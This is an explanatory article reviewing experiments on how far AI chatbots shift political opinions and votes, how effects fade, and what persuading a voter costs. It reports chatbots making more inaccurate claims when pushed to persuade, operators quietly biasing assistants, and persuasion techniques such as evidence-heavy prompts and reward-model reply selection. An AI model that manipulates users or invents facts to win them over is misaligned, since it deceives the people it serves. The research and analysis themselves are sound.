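# AI persuasion, propaganda and information control as fast routes to political power

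## The claim that AI influence could become political power within months

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do, mostly through large language models, the software that writes fluent text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Propaganda, the organised promotion of a political message, is far older than AI. So is information control, which includes censorship, the ownership of newspapers and broadcasters, and more recently the ordering of what people see online. Researchers have returned to these subjects because language models make persuasive text cheap to produce, and because a few companies run the chatbots and social media feeds that much of the world uses. Some researchers worry that whoever controls these channels could quickly turn them into political power.

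### Why information looks like the fast route

Most ways of turning AI into control over a country are slow. Autonomous weapons have to be built in factories, and an army then has to buy them and learn to use them. A surveillance agency needs equipment, analysts and a budget. Large projects have always needed many people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs 1.5 million. She expects that AI workforces will eventually remove the need to hire staff and convince them that a project is acceptable. Until then, hiring and construction limit how fast these projects can move.

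An information channel skips most of this because its audience is already connected. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a paper by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the University of Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and other universities. The company that operates a chatbot can change its behaviour for all its users at once. It can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that users normally do not see) or change the post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned language). The owner of a social network can do the same with the feed algorithm, which chooses and orders the posts each user sees.

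Changes in post-training can make a model more persuasive even when it gets no bigger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed were equal in scale and differed only in post-training, and found the later one 3.5 percentage points more persuasive. Persuasive ability may also arrive early. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that persuasion suits machine learning because each exchange is short and gives plenty of feedback on whether it worked.

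None of this settles how long the political result takes. Conversion time, the time between having a capability and getting a political result from it, includes the weeks or years it takes for people to come across the message, change their minds and get an occasion to act. Hadshar's illustrative scenario, in which AI advisers gradually come to filter what everyone reads, runs from 2029 to 2035. The claim that influence could become power within months is stronger than any she commits to, and it needs separate evidence.

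### The chain from reach to a decision

Influence has to pass through several steps before it becomes power. Reach is the number of people a system or platform could show a message to. Exposure means that a person receives the message and pays attention to it. The persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people who received the message and a comparable group who did not. Researchers express it in percentage points (pp), so a move from 40% to 45% support, or from 40 to 45 on a 0–100 attitude scale, is 5 pp. Decay is the fading of that difference over weeks and months. Finally, there has to be an event whose outcome depends on opinion, such as a vote, a crisis or a coup.

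In a hypothetical country with 10 million voters, one candidate's allies control a popular chatbot and set it to argue for him.

| Link | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60% of voters use the chatbot | 6,000,000 |
| Exposure | 5% of those users discuss the election with it | 300,000 |
| Persuasion effect | 10 pp more of them come to support the candidate | 30,000 |
| Decay | one third of the effect survives to polling day | 10,000 |

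Ten thousand votes are 0.1% of the electorate. If every one is a switch from the rival, the gap between the candidates moves by 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close race. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would yield 20,000 votes. Even if it converted every person it talked to and the effect never faded, it would gain only 300,000 votes, or 3%, because nobody else discussed the election with it. If the operator instead got half its users to discuss the election, with the original persuasiveness and fading, it would gain 100,000 votes, ten times the first result.

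The calculation overstates the chatbot's influence by treating a shift in opinion as a shift in votes. A 10-point rise on an attitude scale can come from many people warming slightly to a position without any of them voting differently. The calculation also multiplies averages, but people who choose to discuss an election with a chatbot may be unusually open to argument or unusually set in their views.

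AI persuasion may have little political effect if it fades before the decision it is meant to influence. An effect that has mostly faded after ten months would do little to change a vote held a year later. The outcome of a coup may be clear within days, which leaves little time for the effect to fade but also little time to expose people to the messages.

### Voters, elites and the wider public

AI influence succeeds with voters if it changes the result of an election. The shift in opinion has to exceed the margin, occur in places where the margin is thin, and last until people vote. This is the easiest kind of success to check because ballots are counted.

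Elites are the officials, officers, judges, party figures, owners and editors whose cooperation a ruler needs. Persuading them means changing their allegiance, and winning over a few can be enough. Hadshar notes that in several historical coups a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene. She imagines AI-powered lobbying that targets each member of Congress separately with personalised arguments, offers of money and AI help for the re-election campaign. An experiment that tested only arguments would miss the effect of the money and campaign help. In an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar suggested that narrow groups are probably more important checks on power than the public as a whole, and asked how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse their information in ten or twenty years.

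Members of the wider public only have to acquiesce, which means going along with a ruler without protest, whether or not they approve. Protest depends heavily on common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. People who dislike the government but believe their neighbours support it have good reason to stay at home. A channel of AI influence could therefore prevent a protest without changing anyone's opinion of the government, by changing what people believe about each other. In Hadshar's scenario, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI advisers, which usually run on less advanced versions of those companies' models, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

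### Who expects influence to concentrate, and who doubts it

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded every group of human experts they tested in text conversation, and they describe two ways this could concentrate influence. The companies, campaigns and states with the most resources could deploy the best systems in place of professional persuaders. If all sides have equal access, the leverage could pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. The 2025 paper adds that exclusive access to persuasive post-training could give already powerful actors a substantial advantage. The same experiments also give reason to expect influence to spread more widely, because an open model small enough to run on a laptop matched or beat a much larger commercial one after training for persuasion. Cheap, skilled advocacy might also help small charities and grassroots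 campaigners against richer opponents.

Hadshar argues that courts, elections and other checks on power evolved over centuries to work at human pace. If AI makes events move much faster, elections may be too infrequent to steer them, and people will need AI systems just to decide what deserves their attention. Those systems could favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody considered how the training would skew them. Qureshi raised the objection that people will discount what a text says about the powerful if they know an AI wrote it. Hadshar replied that readers could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead developed habits about what to trust. She worries less about flagrantly unreliable AI advisers, which might lose their users, than about a bias too mild to drive anyone away.

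She calls this interference with people's understanding the least studied of the dynamics she describes, and thinks it probably would not produce extreme concentration of power on its own. She told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving at its late 2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that attention is the main bottleneck, because voters in a campaign already face more messages than they can take in. The internet held plenty of misleading material before language models, much of it unread. The people who consume such material mostly go looking for it, so producing more changes little unless there is unmet demand. Voters also come to an election with party loyalties, often formed early in life, and with group identities that filter what they hear. New information does change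 their beliefs, but usually only slightly and seldom for long. Most people get their political information from a few sources they trust, and those sources have reputations to lose. AI can improve the quality of a fake video, but it does little to make the person who posts it more trustworthy.

Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, but they note that participants in those studies were paid to take part and that conventional campaign methods are currently easier to scale. They limit their argument to broadly democratic countries. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues similarly expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes of opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. They make exceptions for actors with little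 capacity, who gain most when AI makes monitoring and content production easier, and for states that control AI development and can embed their preferred narratives in the models.

In the opinion piece *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries less about persuasion than about other threats. He argues that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media could erode trust in all of them. He also argues that elected leaders with authoritarian instincts already break legal limits, and that business and media elites acquiesce without being persuaded by AI.

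The camps disagree less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves list limited attention among the barriers, along with restricted access to platforms and messaging systems, and they note that pieces of digital content differ far more in exposure than in persuasiveness. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect, so there is only weak support so far for the common hope that audiences will dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made.

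They differ more over who controls the trusted channel. Simon and Altay's argument depends on trusted sources behaving well, and they allow that a flood of AI content would be concerning where people are unsure whom to trust and have little control over what they see. In Hadshar's case, the trusted adviser is itself biased. Evidence that fake videos from strangers have failed is therefore of little use in judging the threat from a quiet change to an assistant that someone consults every day. Simon and Altay also draw on the 2024 elections, while Hadshar is reasoning about systems far more capable than any at that time.

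### What a persuasion experiment measures

Almost all the figures in this debate come from randomised experiments. In their 2026 attitude studies, Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on 0–100 scales before and after a text conversation. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something neutral.

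Suppose the persuaded group and the neutral group both start at an average rating of 40, and the persuaded group finishes at 52 and the neutral group at 42. The persuasion effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because ratings rose by 2 points even among people whom nobody tried to persuade. This subtraction works because people are randomly assigned to the groups, so age, party, mood and everything else differ between the groups only by chance. In groups of a thousand or more, these chance differences are small. The confidence interval gives the range of effects compatible with the result, given those differences.

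Dropouts can bias the comparison if, for example, people who dislike being argued with leave the persuaded group, because the remaining group will then look more persuadable than the original one. In two of the four 2026 studies, the dropout rate differed between groups, though it was at most 5% overall. The AI's advantage over human persuaders remained when the researchers recalculated under unfavourable assumptions about who had left. For the 2025 paper, the team gave everyone who dropped out their original rating, as if the conversation had not changed their views, and the main results held.

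Even a sound experiment of this kind estimates only one step toward political power. Exposure is close to 100%, since participants earn about £12 an hour and the typical conversation in the 2026 attitude studies lasted 14 minutes. At home, many of the same people might never open such a conversation, or might close it after one reply. In a survey, no opponent responds the next day. The persuader is also a stranger, while much everyday persuasion comes from friends or doctors. The subject matters too. For its first ten issues, the 2025 team deliberately picked proposals with moderate public support, which left opinions room to move in either direction. A voter's attachment to a party may leave much less room.

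Payment is not the whole explanation, however, because participants in the 2025 studies could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. Politeness towards the researchers is also a poor explanation for the small part of the AI's effect that was still detectable five to ten months later in the 2026 follow-up. Effects could even be larger in ordinary life than in a survey, since people may return to the same chatbot many times, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

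## How far one conversation with an AI moves opinion

Most of the evidence on how far a single conversation with an AI changes opinion comes from three large sets of experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) measured changes of opinion on British policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025) measured changes in candidate preference before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters.

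Immediately after a conversation with an AI, people's opinions on policy usually differed from a control group's by 9 to 13 percentage points. Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump moved by less than 4 points. Whenever researchers questioned people again a month or more later, most of the shift had disappeared.

### Opinions about policies and about candidates

The *Science* experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions spread across left and right. After a conversation with a model instructed to argue for a position, people's agreement with that position was on average 9.4 percentage points higher than the control group's. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 percentage points.

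Those averages mix strong and weak set-ups, and a campaign would use only the strong ones. To estimate what a campaign could achieve, the researchers used one part of their results to pick the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data, and another part to measure their effect, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 percentage points on average and 26.1 among people who had started out opposed.

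Part of the effect comes from conversation itself. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 percentage points (pp), while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9 pp. The figures for the larger GPT-4.5 were 6.9 and 10.5 pp. An earlier and smaller American experiment, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), did not find interactive messages clearly better than a generic one.

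Voters' opinions of candidates might well be harder to change than their views on, say, a planning rule, because they hold them more firmly. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron also reports that chatbots moved opposition voters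 by about 10 points in 2025 experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. They compared people who had talked with one candidate's chatbot to those who had talked with the rival's.

| Election | Chatbot argued for | Extra share who would vote for that candidate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
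| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These gaps are larger than they would be against a neutral group, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the other side. A more cautious measure is the change within one group from before the conversation to after it. That change was 2.1 pp for Harris and 1.4 pp for Trump, and in Canada 5.0 pp for Carney and 7.2 pp for Poilievre.

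It is unclear why Americans moved so much less. Earlier experiments on human campaigning found that voters respond more to information about candidates they know less about, and by September 2024 few Americans probably had much left to learn about Trump. This could also explain why the pro-Harris chatbot had a larger effect, since Harris had been a presidential candidate for only a few weeks. If familiarity is the reason, chatbots would matter most in contests with little-known candidates, such as local races and party primaries, and in referendums on unfamiliar questions.

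In the US, the pro-Trump chatbot also raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Neither chatbot lowered the stated likelihood of voting among the other candidate's supporters. Most people had already put their likelihood at 100%, so the gains came mainly from those who had not. In Canada and Poland, the effects on turnout intentions were less consistent.

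Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not recur in real politics. The warning could have made people wary, in which case an AI that didn't disclose its aim would be more persuasive. It could also have made them more attentive than they would be at home.

### Against advertisements and skilled people

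In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots changed opinion more than a video advertisement did. In August 2025 they randomly assigned people to watch a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, talk with a chatbot, or watch something unrelated to politics. The video and the chatbot both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

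For a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the effect of a similar advertisement from an experiment of their own, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 percentage points for the advertisement, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The comparison is weaker, but it also favors the chatbots. In the earlier experiment, which used Anthropic's older Claude 3.5, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

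A typical conversation ran to seven turns, with over 600 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement lasted no more than a minute. This difference may not matter to a campaign choosing between the two formats, but the result does not show that a chatbot's arguments are more persuasive per minute. The figures also count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support, so they cannot be compared directly with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

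Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders the same task as the AI, in the same chat window. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or a machine. The researchers paid the human persuaders generously and prepared them well. The persuaders included tournament winners from the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for a British fundraising firm.

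| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

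The debaters had even chosen the ten issues that all the human groups argued. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved their partner, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but gained only about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. In the attitude experiments with laypeople and debaters, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points, while the best human persuader moved it by 9.9. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

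The setting favoured the AI in some ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which also stopped people using prepared passages. Everyone had to type, although canvassers and debaters may do better face to face.

People give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, so the last experiment in the series measured donations. People talked with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from donors giving more, and a smaller part from more people donating. Donating is real behaviour, but giving a few pence of money the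 participants had only just received is weak evidence about votes or large donations. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also tested petition signing, which bears more directly on politics.

### Model size, training and instructions

Larger models are only modestly more persuasive. The *Science* experiments included open models that the researchers trained for conversation in exactly the same way, which isolates the effect of size. Among these, each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, added 1.8 percentage points. Across all the models, the gain was 1.6 points. At that rate, a model with a hundred times the compute of the frontier models of early 2025 would move opinion only about 3 points more than the baseline of 10.6. A much steeper rise would give a lasting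 lead to the few companies that can afford the largest models.

Among commercial models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1 pp), both of which the researchers believed to be much larger. Extra size helps even less with single written messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found the largest models only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. They detected no gain from extra size once a model could stay coherent and on topic.

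Training for persuasion did more, at least for weaker models. The team first trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which added a negligible 0.3 pp. They also trained a second system, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 pp to the open models' baseline of 7.3 pp, but only 0.6 pp to the commercial models' baseline of 9.8 pp. Commercial models may produce such similar drafts that picking the best one adds little.

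Prompting made the model nearly as persuasive as the reward model did and was much cheaper. The researchers compared eight prompts, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader mostly listens and draws out the other person's experiences. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Anyone with access to a commercial model can write such a prompt in a minute, so this advantage is hard for one actor to keep.

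Chen and colleagues compared newer commercial models in November 2025, this time having the chatbots argue against each participant's view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, raising the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The uncertainty ranges overlap, but a Claude model had also led and Grok 4 had also trailed in August. The chatbots were more effective when they argued for the liberal side of an issue. That may reflect the models, the two issues, or the conservatives who sign up for online surveys, and Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations with this design.

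The newest systems in the 2026 study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Developers have since released stronger models, and as of October 2026 no published experiment of this kind appears to cover them. Results so far show no clear jump in persuasiveness with each generation. The AI in the 2026 study moved opinion by about 13 percentage points with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with nearly 12 for GPT-4o in early 2025. That comparison is loose, because the issues and participants differed and the 2026 average still includes GPT-4o. A company that trained a frontier model specifically to persuade might get a larger gain than ordinary releases have shown.

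### Why more claims persuade more people

The researchers attribute AI's lead to the number of checkable claims it makes, meaning statements of fact that someone could look up, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. In the *Science* experiments, the prompts and training methods that persuaded more people also tended to produce more claims. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with a 0.3 pp larger effect. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all experimental conditions and 75% among commercial models. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by forbidding some chatbots to use them. In Canada, the share of people who would vote for Poilievre then rose by 2.5 pp after a conversation with a chatbot supporting him,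 compared with 7.2 pp when the chatbot could use facts.

A human persuader cannot type as many claims as an AI. In the 2026 study, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore built a slower, terser version of the AI. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and they reset its target length every day so that its messages averaged roughly as many words as the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. People stayed in the conversation about as long, at 6.4 turns against 6.5, so the original AI's lead had not come from keeping them talking.

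People's ratings of the slowed AI also fit the explanation. They rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human than before. The AI's claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average persuasion effect.

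Slowing the AI, however, changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of its claims all at once. The experiment therefore traces the AI's lead to the volume of its writing but does not prove that the claims in that writing cause it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long messages arriving instantly may also leave people less time to think of objections. In that case they would have expected the AI's effects to fade faster than the humans', which did not happen.

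The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness either. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four to five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or a human touch may have made up part of the difference.

Even if the number of claims is what matters, the data cannot show why. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing any item on it. If a long list works as a signal, padding would be as effective as research. If people need to hear one particular argument, a persuader who knew them well could use far fewer words.

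Chen and colleagues tested the same facts-and-evidence prompt and got a different result, which depended on the model.

| Model, November 2025 | Plain instruction to persuade (pp) | Facts-and-evidence prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4.1, had also fallen from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points in August, so the drop for GPT-5 was not a fluke of one survey. The researchers had a language model score 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Explicit sources and numbers had no detectable link to how far people's opinions moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 made them unusually often under the plain instruction.

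However, a chatbot may well suggest action only once a person seems convinced, in which case the suggestion would follow the change of mind rather than cause it. The scores also measured how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, not how many claims it contained. The result still weakens any general rule that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. The slowed-AI test remains the better evidence that volume matters because it altered the AI's output directly.

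### What happens to accuracy

A chatbot that tries to persuade with many facts may run out of true ones. The *Science* team had a language model with web access check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but this share fell wherever persuasion rose. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it more persuasive but lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points. In the set-ups the team selected to be most persuasive, chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

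The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. Waldron reports that David Rand, an author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them. In all three countries of the election experiments, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one.

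In the 2026 study, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims added as much as true ones to people's sense that they had learned something. An operator who wanted to win an argument quickly would therefore lose little by making false claims, unless someone else checked them and told the same people what they found.

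### Tailoring arguments to the individual

Many fears about AI persuasion concern microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to what the sender knows about each recipient. It became notorious after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used it in the 2016 Brexit referendum and American presidential election. Microtargeting can work only if different arguments persuade different people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that researchers dispute this premise, although most scholars accept that microtargeting is persuasive.

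Early trials with language models had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to give a little more to politicians who used them. The ratings measured people's opinions of the messages, not changes in their views. Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

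The *Science* experiments were large enough to detect a small effect from personalisation, and they found one. In one method, the researchers gave the model the person's starting rating and a written explanation of their view. In another, they trained the model on conversations labelled with nine further facts, including age, gender, ideology and party. The third used a reward model to choose each reply based on all this information. Together these methods added 0.43 pp to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 pp. In Poland, Lin and colleagues detected no difference in stated vote choice between chatbots that used personal information and chatbots that did not, though the personalised pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did more to bring out his supporters.

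Giving a model personal details about someone may add little to its persuasiveness, partly because any conversation is already tailored. A person who objects that a policy costs too much will get a reply about cost, whether or not the model knows their age. Personal details can add only what the person has not already revealed.

These results do not settle how persuasive everyday chatbots could be. An assistant that remembers months of conversation has far more information about a person than a dozen survey answers provide. It could recall which arguments had worked on that person before, or raise a subject when the person was already worried about it. The person might also trust it because it had helped with tax forms or homework. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. But if people differ little in what convinces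 them, as the small gains suggest, more information about them will not help much. Any large advantage of memory would then have to come from trust and repeated contact.

### What is left after months

The 2025 experiments measured opinions again after about a month. For conversations with GPT-4o on British policy, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. For the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The immediate effect in the American election was under 4 points, so a third of it is about one point.

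In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from their human-versus-AI experiments, who rated the same positions again five to ten months later (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The uncertainty range for the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so anything from a few per cent to a quarter of the original shift may have survived. The team had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, the researchers could not detect that those who had talked to the AI gave more than those who had had a neutral conversation.

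The follow-ups suggest that the effect on opinion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, about one ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, but the 2026 study found 14%. The studies used different models and issues, so this pattern is approximate, but it means that timing matters a great deal to anyone hoping to influence a vote. The hypothetical campaign in the previous section kept a third of its effect until polling day, which corresponds to conversations held about a month before. If it had held them the previous winter, it would have kept about a seventh.

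Repeated conversations could counter this fading. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 12 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next one a month later. If the shifts simply added up, the person's opinion would eventually be 20 points from its starting position just after each conversation and 8 points from it just before the next. Adding the shifts is a generous assumption, because a second conversation on the same subject would repeat many of the same arguments, and people who have already moved have less room to move again. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people initially cool towards a position and 3.7 pp among those already fairly warm.

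None of these studies measured such a cycle. Many participants took part in several sessions, but within each study every session covered a different issue. A proper test of repetition would follow the same people through weeks of conversation about one subject, while a control group spent those weeks discussing something else. An operator whose users return every day could run that test on them without telling anyone, which outside researchers cannot do.

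## From changed opinions to changed election results

A campaign has to find a way to start the conversations that an experimenter can count on. In the receive-then-accept model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in 1992, a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it and change her view. A message that persuades one in five of the people it reaches, but reaches only one voter in a thousand, wins over one voter in 5,000.

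### What a persuaded voter costs

The experiments described so far measured acceptance. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated both steps and used them to calculate the cost of persuasion. It began with two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants in all. In December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state college tuition, to discuss the same policy with a chatbot that supported it, or to watch something unrelated. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human or admitted to being AI made no detectable difference.

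Few campaigns would broadcast a three-minute video, so the second experiment used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model and covered three issues, one of them argued from the conservative side. The chatbot again did no better than the advertisement. The group's later tests, with newer models, favoured the chatbots, but campaigns would still have to get voters to engage with them.

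To estimate the cost of persuading a voter, Chen and colleagues had to guess how much of the survey effect would remain outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to watch carefully. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners about YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median estimate was 14% of the survey effect, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate, which reduces the 5-point lasting effect to 0.05 points, or one persuaded person per 2,000 views. Practitioners reported paying $50 per thousand views in 2024, so each persuaded voter would cost $100.

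The researchers looked for people willing to talk to the chatbot. They assumed that the full 5-point effect would carry over, so that 20 conversations would persuade one person.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style advertisements on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
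| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of those two assumptions. If advertisements kept 14% of their survey effect, as the median expert thought, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At Google's price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, they would cost between $5 and $16 even if they kept only 1%. If the chatbot also lost 86% of its effect outside the survey, its cost per persuaded voter would rise to between $340 and $530. That reduction is probably too large, since someone who has chosen to chat is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. But the researchers noticed from the transcripts that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey-takers did.

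Both prices also underestimate what it costs to win a vote. The 5 points measure support for a tuition policy, and a person can change her mind about tuition without changing which party she votes for.

Chen and colleagues judged that the chatbot was limited more by how many people it could reach than by its price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to every one of them would yield 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing it to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That estimate may be too high, because a university ran these advertisements and people respond more readily to universities than to other senders.

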